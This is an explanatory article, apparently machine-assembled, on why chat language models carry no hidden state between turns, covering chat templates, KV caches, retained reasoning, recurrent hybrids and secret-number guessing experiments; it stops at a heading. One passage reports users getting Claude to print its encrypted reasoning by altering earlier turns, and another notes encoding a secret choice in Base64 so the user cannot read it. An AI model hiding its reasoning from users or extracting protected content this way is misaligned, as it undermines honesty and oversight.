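# Why language models keep no internal state between turns, and how they reconstruct what a user wants from the transcript

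## How a chat becomes the input to a language model

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply, and the transcript is the messages as the user sees them. For each new reply, the network receives the whole conversation again from the beginning instead of resuming where it left off. This is why the assistant appears to remember earlier messages. If a user asks for a name for a grey cat and rejects the first suggestion with the words "Something shorter", the network receives the original request and the rejected name along with those two words, so it can suggest a shorter cat name.

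In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described language models as "stateless function calls". The function's input is everything both sides have written so far plus the user's new message, and its output is what should come next. "Stateless" means that nothing carries over from one call to the next except what the caller passes in again. How well this description holds depends on what goes into the function, and that includes much more than the transcript.

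### Tokens, weights and sampling

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Willison estimates that a token is about three quarters of a word. Before the model runs, software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with an integer, its number in a fixed vocabulary. The OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explains this step in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an account of how OpenAI's coding agent works. From this list of integers, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability would fall on "Paris".

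The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. A reply is the result of many such steps, and it ends when the model produces a special token that means "stop". In symbols, if *c* is the input and *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

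P(reply | *c*) = P(*y*₁ | *c*) × P(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *c*, *y*₁, … *y*ₙ₋₁).

Each factor depends on the input and the part of the reply already written. Because sampling involves chance, the same input can lead to different replies.

Two kinds of numbers do the work inside the network. The weights are the billions of numbers that fix how the network turns input into probabilities. The activations are the numbers that the network computes at each token and layer while it processes a particular text. Weights come from training. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text and then train it further on conversations, so that it answers messages well. After that the weights stay as they are, sometimes for months. Willison cites an Anthropic engineer, Jason Clinton, who explained that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same unchanging model file. A user's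 second message can therefore go to a different machine from the first and meet exactly the same model. (Companies may use stored conversations to train a later model, but that is a separate process, and it does nothing for the chat in progress.)

The context is all the tokens the model receives for one reply, and the context window is the limit on its size. The window must hold both the input and the output. GPT-6 Astra, one of the large models of 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page. By Willison's ratio, the whole window is nearly 800,000 words. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to "working memory" and contrasts it with the far larger body of text the model learned from during training.

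### A two-turn chat, written out

Developers who send a conversation to a model usually write it as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. The network cannot take a list of messages. It takes one sequence of tokens, so a small program called a chat template joins the messages together and puts special tokens, the role markers, between them. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide has it, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models.)

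Suppose the instructions for the cat conversation, known as the system prompt, are "You are a helpful assistant." The user wrote "Suggest a name for my grey cat.", the assistant replied "How about Pewter?", and the user has just sent "Something shorter." In OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, a common layout that PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* page reproduces, each message begins with an opening marker and the name of its role and ends with a closing marker. The model's input for the second reply is one sequence containing all four messages in order, with the roles "system", "user", "assistant" and "user". After them come another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

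The model receives its own earlier words as input in the same form as the user's, distinguished only by the markers. Hugging Face warns that without the unfinished "assistant" at the end, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

These markers have no inherent meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as "structural delimiters that the model learns to parse". *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that different model families mark the same role with quite different special tokens. Hugging Face shows two chat models derived from the same base model, Mistral-7B, that use different markers. Either model would perform drastically worse with the other's markers.

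Because earlier replies arrive as text, someone other than the model can write them. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, states that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". Its example also shows how the input grows. The first request contains only "Hello, Claude" and counts as 12 input tokens, more than the words themselves would need, presumably because of the formatting around them. The next request contains that greeting, the reply "Hello!" and a new question, and counts as 30.

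A message's role marker can change a model's internal activations even when the text stays the same. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, so that the three inputs differed only in how the template marked that message's role. In 13 of 25 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), the activations distinguished the assistant version from the other two. Seven of those 13, and none of the other 12, also distinguished it in their answers when asked who had written the message. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with probability 0.77 for the assistant version and at most 0.07 for the others.

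Li and colleagues then edited the activations. They replaced the assistant version's values with the user version's along the few directions where the two differed most. The answer "you" almost disappeared in all six models they edited. The researchers had supplied the test messages, so these models identify a message as their own by its label, not by any memory of writing it.

The context also contains text that nobody in the conversation typed. According to Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation*, the template for SmolLM2, a small model, inserts a sentence stating the model's name and maker whenever the developer supplies no system prompt. In OpenAI's sample input for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, the system message states the current date and the month in which the model's knowledge ends. A model that correctly states today's date may therefore be getting it from the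 context. Codex, the coding agent that Bolin describes, adds the user's working folder before the user's first message, under the role "user".

### Attention and the KV cache

Inside the network, each token starts as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The layers have to bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, which they do through a mechanism called attention. In the cat conversation, the word "shorter" means little until attention connects it to "name" and "Pewter".

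At each layer, the network computes three further lists of numbers from each token's activations: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what this position is looking for, the key describes what a position has to offer, and the value is the information that it passes on. To update token *i*, the network compares the query of *i* with the key of every token *j* up to and including *i*. It turns the results into weights that add up to one, and then mixes the values in those proportions:

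weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

output(*i*) = Σⱼ≤ᵢ weight(*i*, *j*) × *v*ⱼ

Here *d* is the length of each query and key list, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from getting too large. If the query at "shorter" matches the key at "Pewter" well, much of the value at "Pewter" is added to the activations at "shorter". Real models run many of these comparisons in parallel in every layer, and few are this easy to interpret.

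The attention sums run only over tokens up to *i*, so the activations at "Pewter" depend on the system prompt, the first user message and the words "How about", but not on anything later. When the user adds "Something shorter.", the keys and values at "Pewter" do not change.

That makes it wasteful to compute them again for every new token, so serving software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache. To produce the next token, the network computes a query, key and value for the newest token only and compares its query with the stored keys. The cache takes up a lot of memory. A model with 32 layers, each with 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers, stores 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers for every token, or about 6.5 billion for a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

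A server can also keep the cache after the reply is finished and reuse it in the next turn, which developers call prompt caching or prefix caching. This works only if the new input begins with exactly the same tokens as the old one, so Codex avoids changing anything early in the context. If the user switches to another folder halfway through, Codex appends a message with the new location and leaves the old message alone. Bolin recalls a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order. This made the cache useless, and the server had to process the text again, which adds time and expense. Whether a cache that outlives a turn makes the model any less stateless depends on what one means by state.

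### Reasoning tokens

Many current models generate reasoning tokens before the visible reply. The model samples these tokens like any others and they join the sequence, so the tokens of the visible reply can attend to them. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* gives the example of gpt-oss, which first produces a special token for a channel named "analysis", writes its reasoning there, and then switches to a channel named "final". Ordinary software recognizes these markers and hides the analysis from the user. According to OpenAI, models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. These tokens take up room in the context window even though they are hidden.

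Whether reasoning from earlier turns stays in the context depends on the model. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 left it out by default, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it by default. According to Anthropic, its Opus models keep earlier reasoning starting with Claude Opus 4.5 and its Sonnet models starting with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the server removes it for older models in both lines.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude can build on earlier reasoning only when the program that calls the model sends that reasoning back with the messages. Switching models mid-conversation can prevent this. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot use reasoning written by Claude Fable 5.1, so the server drops it and Opus answers without it.

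In the cat conversation, the model might have listed "Ash", "Soot" and "Pewter" in its reasoning before it suggested "Pewter". Whether that list is still in the context when the user asks for something shorter depends on a setting, but the transcript on the user's screen looks the same either way.

### The model, the serving system and the chat product

People can misunderstand one another about whether "the AI" is stateless because the term can refer to the model, the serving system or the chat product. The model is the network with its fixed weights, which turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next token. The serving system is the software around the model that applies the chat template, samples tokens and manages the KV cache. The chat product, such as the ChatGPT app, stores the transcript and determines what to send to the serving system.

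Willison's term "stateless function" refers to the model, whereas Anthropic calls its Messages API stateless by default because the serving system does not keep the conversation. The developer's program therefore has to send the full history with every request. Anthropic also offers a test feature in which the server keeps the conversation for a short time and the developer sends only what is new. OpenAI likewise describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", but it will store a conversation for developers who want that. They can then refer to the previous response by an identification number and send only the next message.

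This convenience changes who keeps the text, but the model still needs all of it as input, so OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens in the chain. Bolin reports that Codex does not use the feature, partly because some customers do not allow OpenAI to retain their data. Codex instead sends the entire history every time, so the total amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length.

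Chat products are rarely stateless. They save transcripts for months, and many insert notes from earlier conversations into the context. Ronacher (2025), in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*, complains that developers can't see much of what providers add, including tool definitions, search results and reasoning. A product can also leave out parts of the transcript. Anthropic says that chat interfaces such as claude.ai may manage a full context window "first in, first out", removing the oldest messages first. The user can still scroll up and read those messages, but the model doesn't receive them when it produces the next reply.

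## What persistent internal state means and why transformers have none

A user who has just read "How about Pewter?" might ask which other names came close. The assistant will probably have an answer, perhaps "Ash", and it is natural to suppose that the answer comes from something left over from the first turn. For that to be true, the system would need persistent internal state: information from an earlier turn that affects later replies and that nobody could recompute from the weights and the context. If *W* stands for the weights, *C* for the context of the later turn and *Z* for some fact about the earlier turn, then *Z* is persistent internal state when it makes a difference to the reply even though *W* and *C* stay the same:

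P(reply | *W*, *C*, *Z*) ≠ P(reply | *W*, *C*).

Persistent internal state is narrower than what people usually mean by memory. It excludes the word "Pewter", which affects the second reply but is in the context. It also excludes the activations that the network computed at "Pewter". These affect the second reply through the KV cache, but a server that lost them could recompute them from the text.

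Most chat models are transformers, networks that use attention to move information between tokens. A transformer served in the ordinary way cannot have such a *Z*.

### Why an unwritten choice leaves no trace

Call the tokens of the context *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ. The network first turns each token and its position into a starting list of numbers, *h*₀(*i*) = *E*(*x*ᵢ, *i*). Each layer *l* then computes new activations at position *i* from the previous layer's activations at positions up to *i*:

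*h*ₗ(*i*) = *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁(1), … *h*ₗ₋₁(*i*)).

The weights fix the functions *E* and *F*ₗ. The initial activation *h*₀(*i*) depends only on *x*ᵢ. If the activations of one layer depend only on the tokens up to their own position, then so do the activations of the next layer, because *F*ₗ has no other inputs. By induction, this holds for every layer. The network computes the keys and values at position *i* in layer *l* from *h*ₗ₋₁(*i*), so they also depend only on the weights and the tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ.

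*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics …* (Pakniyat, 2026) proves, component by component, that adding a token to the sequence leaves the activations of earlier tokens unchanged. Its running example is GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model. The new token adds one row to the bottom of each table of activations, and almost every operation in the network treats each row separately. Attention does mix rows, but when computing each row, the network sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which gives that token a weight of exp(−∞) = 0.

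The network predicts the next token using only the last layer's activations at the last position. The probabilities for *x*ₙ₊₁ therefore depend only on the weights and the context.

The remaining ingredient is chance. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that the randomness of sampling enters later computation only through the token that the model emits. Suppose, for simplicity, that each cat name is a single token and that the network gives "Ash" a probability of 0.5, "Soot" 0.3 and "Pewter" 0.2. The sampler can draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and choose "Ash" if *u* is below 0.5, "Soot" if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "Pewter" if it is higher. Draws of 0.85 and 0.97 both produce "Pewter", and everything the network computes afterwards is the same in both cases. In general, if *u*₁, … *u*ₙ₋₁ are all the earlier draws, then

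P(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, … *x*ₙ, *u*₁, … *u*ₙ₋₁) = P(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, … *x*ₙ).

The random draws used to sample tokens affect the network's later computation only through the tokens themselves. Developers can make the draws repeatable by fixing the sampler's seed, but the network still never receives them as input.

A random choice is therefore lost unless the model writes it down. But the probability of 0.5 for "Ash" depends only on the context, so the network will compute it again whenever it processes the same words, and activations that reflect it may well help the model answer the user's question about other names. Similarly, if a model asked to think of a number always settled internally on 37 when given exactly those words, 37 would be recoverable from the text. The model cannot, however, pick one of several possibilities at random, leave it unwritten and act on it later, the way a person hosting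 a guessing game can.

Pakniyat also considers a window of fixed length from which the oldest tokens drop out as new ones arrive. The text in the window is then a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If the software always takes the most probable token and the model writes without interruption, the same window always leads to the same continuation. There are only finitely many possible windows, so one must eventually recur, and the model then repeats the text between the two occurrences forever. A network with some further memory could break out of the loop, because its memory could differ even when the text in the window was the same.

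### The KV cache as a state

The same proof appears to support an objection. Pakniyat describes the KV cache as an exact internal state and criticizes the machine learning literature for treating it as merely a way to save time. In systems theory, a system's state is any summary of its past inputs that, together with new inputs, determines how it will behave. The cache fits this definition because, if *X*ₙ is the cache after *n* tokens and *w* is the next token, a fixed function gives the new cache, *X*ₙ₊₁ = φ(*X*ₙ, *w*), and another gives the probabilities of the token after that.

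The cache is a state in the systems-theory sense, but it contains nothing that the tokens and weights do not already determine. Pakniyat proves that a network working from the cache gives exactly the same result as one that processes the whole sequence again. The cache is therefore compatible with the claim that transformers have no persistent internal state, because that claim uses "state" in a different sense.

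Ronacher takes the opposite view. He writes that a developer who replays the tokens will regain the text but not "the exact derived state the model had built". As a statement about the mathematics, this is wrong. He may still be right in practice about developers who use a company's API, the interface through which their programs call the model. They often cannot see all the tokens that the provider added, so they cannot replay the whole sequence themselves. The missing information is in hidden text, however, and the provider can replay it. (Ronacher adds that he is probably missing some subtleties.)

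Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*) in the last digit. A graphics processor may group its additions differently depending on how many tokens it processes at once and which other users' requests it handles at the same time. The keys and values that a server stored while writing the first reply may therefore differ very slightly from those it would recompute in the second turn. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one is chosen, and a reply based on the stored values may then differ from one based on recomputed values from that token onward.

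These last digits meet the literal definition of persistent internal state, because they come from an earlier turn, can affect a later reply, and are not determined by the text alone. But they depend on how the hardware grouped its sums, not on the sampler's draws, so they cannot record that the assistant had privately settled on "Ash". They also disappear when the server deletes the cache. A transformer therefore has no persistent internal state apart from rounding errors, which cannot store a decision.

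### Where a chat system could keep a secret

A deployed assistant includes much more than a network, so the proof alone does not settle whether it can store a secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag considered whether each part of such a system could hold a secret number for the length of a game. The table follows their inventory and gives each part's lifetime from the provider's documentation where available.

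| Place | How long it lasts | Can it hold a secret from one turn to the next? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer replaces the model | No. All users share them, and chatting does not change them. |
| Transcript | As long as the conversation | Only by revealing it to the user |
| KV cache | Minutes to a day | No. The tokens determine its contents. |
| Reasoning tokens | One turn or the whole conversation | Yes, if the system keeps them and the model writes the secret there |
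| Long-term memory | Across conversations | Not reliably. Users can read the entries, and the product decides which to retrieve. |
| Storage behind a tool | As long as the developer chooses | Yes |

The KV cache is the shortest-lived item in the table, though it looks the most like a mind that persists between messages. vLLM, a widely used serving program, gives each request its own cache and frees the memory when the request ends. Some providers keep a copy a little longer. According to Microsoft's *Prompt caching*, Azure usually clears a cache after 5 to 10 minutes without use, and always within an hour, unless an extended option is used to keep it for up to 24 hours. If someone returns to a chat after a weekend, every copy has probably been deleted. The server then recomputes the keys and values from the saved text, and the conversation continues normally.

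The saved text can last much longer. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the company stores responses for 30 days by default. This limit does not apply to responses that a developer attaches to a conversation object, OpenAI's format for long-running chats.

Long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's saved memories, consists of notes that the product puts into the context of later chats. Kocakir and Ugurdag rule it out as a place to hide information because its purpose is to store facts about users, who can inspect it. These are design choices, and a developer could build a memory that users cannot read. A tool can also store hidden information. If the model calls an ordinary program that draws a number and stores it in a database, the number exists even if the model never receives it as input.

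ChatGPT Voice runs on GPT-Live, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Through OpenAI's API, a GPT-Live session starts from earlier text messages, then takes in audio, its transcripts, and any context the developer's program adds. Although a spoken conversation feels continuous, Kocakir and Ugurdag found no place in the default session where the model could store something unspoken.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic treat earlier reasoning

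The table's entry for reasoning tokens is the most complicated, partly because both companies have changed how they handle these tokens. OpenAI, for example, began keeping earlier reasoning by default with GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's current guide describes a developer setting with the values "current_turn" and "all_turns". With "current_turn", the model receives only the reasoning from the turn in progress, while "all_turns" adds any compatible reasoning available from earlier turns. *Using GPT-5.6* recommends "all_turns" when a task's goals and assumptions stay stable, and "current_turn" when the earlier reasoning is no longer relevant. The GPT-6 models can also reuse earlier reasoning, according to *Using GPT-6*.

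Anthropic's newer Opus and Sonnet models, its Fable and Mythos models, and Claude Haiku 5.5 also keep earlier reasoning by default. For Haiku models up to 4.5, the server removes it by default. Developers can override either default. If the reasoning is kept, the developer pays for it once as output and again as input in each later request.

Models that normally drop earlier reasoning still need it during tool use. When Claude calls a tool, such as a web search, it stops and waits for the result, so one reply spans several requests. The developer must send the reasoning back with the tool's result. Otherwise, Claude would continue the task without the thinking that led to the call.

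When a provider removes reasoning, it also removes the reasoning's indirect influence through stored activations. In the first turn, the network computed the keys and values of "How about Pewter?" with the reasoning in front of those words, so these keys and values may contain information about "Ash" and "Soot". Once the reasoning is gone, the text that follows has a different context, and the server has to recompute the keys and values of the visible reply. Anthropic's *Context editing* confirms that clearing earlier reasoning invalidates the cache from that point on. The rejected names can therefore affect the next turn only through the words of the visible reply.

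This also gives companies a financial reason to keep the model's reasoning in the context. While the reasoning stays there, the beginning of the context does not change, and the server can reuse its cache.

Retained reasoning is the best candidate for a real exception to the rule that assistants keep no state between turns. It can hold private state, which is information the assistant keeps across turns without showing the user. If the model writes "my number is 37" in its reasoning and the system retains it, the choice is fixed and the user cannot read it. But the choice is stored as tokens that become part of the context when they come back in the next request, so it is not persistent internal state as defined above. The distinction matters in practice because text can be copied, moved to another server or deleted.

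Both companies encrypt the reasoning before sending it to developers, who store it unread and send it back with the next message. Anthropic says any readable text that comes with Claude's reasoning is only a summary. The encryption is meant to hinder distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but it did not fully work. According to Anthropic, a user could get Claude to print the contents of a reasoning block by changing the earlier part of the conversation. This is good evidence that retained reasoning reaches the model as ordinary text, since the model could copy it out.

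Anthropic now ties each block of reasoning to everything that came before it, including the system prompt, the tool definitions and all earlier messages. If any of these changes, the request fails or goes ahead without the reasoning. The rule covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026. OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2, so if a developer rewrites an earlier tool result, the API drops the reasoning that follows it. OpenAI also drops reasoning when a developer switches to a different model family or to a less capable model in the same family.

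Retained reasoning can preserve information that the transcript no longer contains. Anthropic tells developers who delete a secret from the history, such as a password, to also delete every block of reasoning after the secret first appears. The model may have repeated the secret in those blocks, and developers who cannot decrypt them have no way to check.

### Why developers build chat systems this way

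Developers could build a network that carried hidden decisions from turn to turn, but they have strong reasons not to. The first is that it would complicate training. A transformer's activations at each position depend only on tokens, and the whole training text is known in advance, so the transformer can process every position at the same time. A single pass over a 1,000-token text trains it on about 1,000 next-token predictions. If the network made private random choices along the way, the training text would not show which choices it should have made, and developers would have to find a way to infer them.

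Serving is also easier because every server loads the same weights, so companies can add servers at busy times and replace broken ones without losing conversations. Caching makes it matter more which server gets a request. According to Cloudflare's *Prompt caching*, cached work helps only if the request reaches the copy of the model that holds it, and the company offers a "session affinity" header (a line in the request) to help route it there. A request that goes elsewhere is only slower and more expensive, whereas it would get the wrong answer if the first machine held a decision that existed nowhere else.

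Users also edit their messages, ask for another reply and start new branches from the middle of a chat. With a transformer, the product only has to send a different list of messages. If someone rewrites the third message of ten, the product sends the first two and the new third, and nothing from the abandoned branch can affect the new one. OpenAI also lets developers branch from stored responses, so two continuations can start from one earlier reply. Changing the history becomes awkward when later material depends on its exact contents, as with retained reasoning. Anthropic warns that programs may need adjustment if they summarize older turns, insert reminders or change the available tools during a conversation.

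The price of this arrangement is repeated work. Suppose that each turn adds 500 tokens, counting the user's message and the reply, and that a conversation lasts 20 turns. Without any reuse between turns, the network processes 500 tokens in the first turn, 1,000 in the second and 10,000 in the twentieth. The total is

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 500 × 210 = 105,000 tokens.

If the server keeps the cache throughout, the network processes each token once, for a total of 20 × 500 = 10,000 tokens. The saving grows with the length of the conversation. After 100 turns, the total would be 2,525,000 tokens without the cache and 50,000 with it.

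Even with the cache, the model has to compare each new token's query with every stored key. In the 20-turn example, each attention unit in each layer makes about 50 million such comparisons with the cache and about 359 million without it, a roughly sevenfold saving instead of tenfold. Cached tokens take up as much of the context window as any others. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write tokens to the cache and a discounted price to read them.

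OpenAI reuses cache entries only on an exact match, so the cache never supplies information from text outside the current input. A provider could save more work by dropping old messages from the context while keeping the cache entries for the messages that followed. Because the network computed those entries with the old messages present, they would still reflect the dropped text, and the system would have persistent internal state.

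### Recurrent and hybrid models

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a state of fixed size instead of keeping separate keys and values for each token. Recurrent layers have returned in new forms because their state, unlike a KV cache, does not grow with the conversation.

A toy example shows how such a state works. Let the state be a single number *s*, starting at 0, and let each new input *x* change it by the rule

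*s*ₜ = ½ *s*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ.

The inputs 2 and then 0 produce the states 2 and 1. The inputs 0 and then 1 produce the states 0 and 1. Both histories end in the same state, so you can't tell from the final number which one occurred. The state compresses the past and loses some of it, but the inputs determine the state completely, so anyone who has them can recompute it.

The same holds for the recurrent layers of current models, although their states are much larger and their update rules are learned. One important design is the Gated DeltaNet, whose state is a matrix *S*. In its basic form the update is

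*S*ₜ = αₜ *S*ₜ₋₁ (*I* − βₜ *k*ₜ *k*ₜᵀ) + βₜ *v*ₜ *k*ₜᵀ,

where *k*ₜ and *v*ₜ are a key and a value for the new token and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The number αₜ, between 0 and 1, makes everything in the state fade a little. The number βₜ controls how far the new value replaces what the state previously held under the same key. The network computes all of these quantities from its activations, so the earlier induction still works if one applies it to positions as well as layers. There is no random draw anywhere in the update.

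A state of 128 by 128 numbers has 16,384 entries, whether the conversation has ten tokens or a million. Exact recall is therefore harder than with attention, which can look up the stored key and value of a particular word. Many developers combine recurrent layers with attention layers. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two large examples: Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which alternates Gated DeltaNet layers with attention layers, and Nemotron 3 Super, which combines attention with Mamba-2, a type of recurrent layer from the state-space family. The serving system for such a hybrid has to manage two kinds of stored activations, a KV cache that grows and a recurrent state that stays the same size.

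The recurrent state is harder to edit than a KV cache. Each entry in a KV cache belongs to one position, although it also reflects the text before it. An entry in a recurrent state mixes contributions from many tokens, so a company can't remove a particular fact by deleting a separate part of the state. Fu and colleagues could still infer private facts from this state after the conversation moved to public subjects. They point out that deleting a fact from the visible prompt does not remove its contribution to a state that the server continues to use.

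When a conversation with a hybrid model outgrows the context window, the serving system can either compute a fresh state from the remaining text or carry the old state forward. If it carries the old state forward, later replies may depend on messages that are no longer in the context, and nobody could recompute that influence from the remaining text. The hybrid then has persistent internal state by the definition given earlier, unlike a transformer served in the ordinary way.

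Even so, the state would contain only what the network had computed from tokens it once processed. Fu and colleagues state as a general rule that, in a fixed model, the history of the prompt determines the recurrent state. The state could still record that a user has a grey cat after the message about the cat had dropped out of the context, but it could not record a name that the assistant had picked at random and never written. To keep such a name, the network would need to draw a random number within its own layers and store the result in the state it carries forward.

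## Whether a model can hold a choice it has not written down

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chat assistant will agree to think of the object, say it has one, and answer questions about it. But as explained above, if it picked an object at random and never wrote it down, that object is gone by the time the first question arrives. Even so, in many of these games the assistant ends by naming something that fits all its answers.

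In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe how an assistant can play a guessing game without having chosen an object. It makes up each answer to agree with the earlier ones. Suppose it has said that the object is alive, is not an animal and is taller than a house. An oak or a palm tree would fit, and nothing has yet settled which it is. Each answer rules out some objects, and the paper describes those that still fit as existing in "superposition", a term from quantum physics that here means a probability distribution over the remaining possibilities.

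They also suggest a test using the button in many chat products that generates the last reply again. If the player gives up and the assistant says the answer was an oak, the player can press the button to get another reply. A person who had been thinking of an oak would name it every time, but the assistant will sometimes name a palm tree.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game as an analogy for the assistant's whole character. They argue that a language model plays a superposition of all the characters consistent with the conversation so far, rather than one fixed person, and they compare it to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. They take no position on whether the network represents these characters internally. They also limit the account to base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, and say the effect of that training is unclear. The point about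 Twenty Questions still applies to assistants, since further training changes the weights but gives the network no new place to store the chosen object.

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of the experiment and compares it to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version" of Twenty Questions. In this party game, the people answering don't agree on an object beforehand, and each answer only has to fit the previous ones.

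The LessWrong post *there is no one there a simple experiment to convince* reports similar variation without random sampling, which could otherwise explain why regenerated replies differ. In its test, the software always took the most probable token. Two conversations with a model from the French company Mistral were identical up to its announcement that it had secretly chosen a number from 1 to 100. The first question then differed, and the model's answer implied a number above 50 in one conversation and 50 or below in the other. The post reports the same result for Claude Opus 4.6. Without randomness, the model could have settled on a number that followed from the shared text, such as 37 every time, but it did not behave as if it had.

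Commenters on the post pointed out that choosing a number and storing it are different problems. A network could in principle compute a number at one position and read it back later through attention, but it can't pick one at random without writing it down. Writing the number in a form the user can't easily read, such as the Base64 encoding, solves both problems. Shanahan and colleagues mention this solution in a footnote. Models can readily use a choice that is in the context. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment with ten numbered options in which the context contained the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The model assigned that option about 99.9% of its answer probability.

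### Adding up the "yes" answers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for a numerical sign of a hidden choice. They told a model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 without saying it. After an acknowledgement, they asked "Is the number you're thinking of 1?" They asked about 2 through 10 in separate conversations with the same beginning, and ran 200 trials for each of the ten numbers.

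If the model really picks a number before the question and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" must add up to one. Let *X* be the number it picks. It answers "yes" to the question about *i* exactly when *X* = *i*, and *X* always has exactly one value, so

Σᵢ P(yes | question about *i*) = Σᵢ P(*X* = *i*) = 1.

The probabilities also add up to one when some numbers are more likely than others. Someone who picks 7 half the time and 3 the other half would say "yes" with probability 0.5 when asked about either number and 0 when asked about any other.

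Huang and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and early 2025. Seven never answered "yes" to any number, and four more had sums below 0.05. (One of these four, OpenAI's o1-mini, has a reported sum of −0.005, which must be a misprint because a sum of frequencies cannot be negative.) The other six had higher sums: 0.205 for o3-mini, 0.465 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and 1.195 for Llama 3.1 405B.

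The sums for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o are about as close to one as 200 trials per number would allow, but they don't show that either model had chosen a number. A model that answered each question at random, with a one-in-ten chance of saying "yes", would also have probabilities that add up to one. Huang and colleagues repeated the game with other ranges, and the results are direct evidence that GPT-4o's sum was luck. A model that had chosen a number would score 1 for every range, but GPT-4o scored 2.18 for the numbers 1 to 3, 2.025 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. In the original game, more than half of its "yes" answers were to the number 7, which is also a favourite of people.

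Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a sum near zero shows only that the model is either not committed or not honest. A model that had a number but denied every guess would produce the same sum as a model that had no number. The researchers suspect that the models answer the way a guessing game usually goes. Any particular guess out of ten is probably wrong, so "no" is the likelier reply.

### Contradictions in games where the object is known

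Huang and colleagues also played a longer game in which the model is asked to think of an object and answer questions such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant or harder than a brick. The questions compare it with 60 reference objects on volume, length, weight, density or hardness. A game ends when the answers contradict one another, for example by making the object heavier than an elephant but lighter than a cat, and the model passes if it gets through 250 questions. GPT-4o passed 13.5% of 200 games, and the smaller GPT-4o mini passed none.

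Huang and colleagues say the main bottleneck is the model's failure to keep an object in mind. They argue that a player with an object in mind needs only one comparison per question, whereas a player without one must check every answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on.

The paper's own control experiment indicates that missing state cannot explain most of the contradictions. Telling GPT-4o at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind raised its pass rate only to 21%. If each question carried the same independent risk of a contradiction, that risk would have fallen only from about 0.8% to about 0.6% per question. Giving the model the correct rankings of the reference objects as well raised the pass rate to 27.5%, so it still contradicted itself in nearly three quarters of the games. Giving it the rankings alone lowered the pass rate to 3%. Part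 of the reason for the remaining contradictions may be that close comparisons recur often, since hardness, for instance, has only five reference objects, and that a single inconsistent answer ends the game.

Huang and colleagues also tested models on a magic trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, repeat them, move some around, set one aside and discard others. If the model follows the steps correctly, the last number left matches the one set aside. Most ordinary models managed this in fewer than 6% of 150 trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, succeeded in all of them. R1 could do this without remembering anything, because Huang and colleagues scripted the assistant's earlier replies. When the final question came, it could invent four numbers in its reasoning and work through the whole routine. The score depends only on whether the two numbers match,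 so a model that answers "seven" to both questions also succeeds.

A model can therefore contradict itself about an object it has been told about and give consistent answers about numbers it has just invented.

### The impossibility theorem

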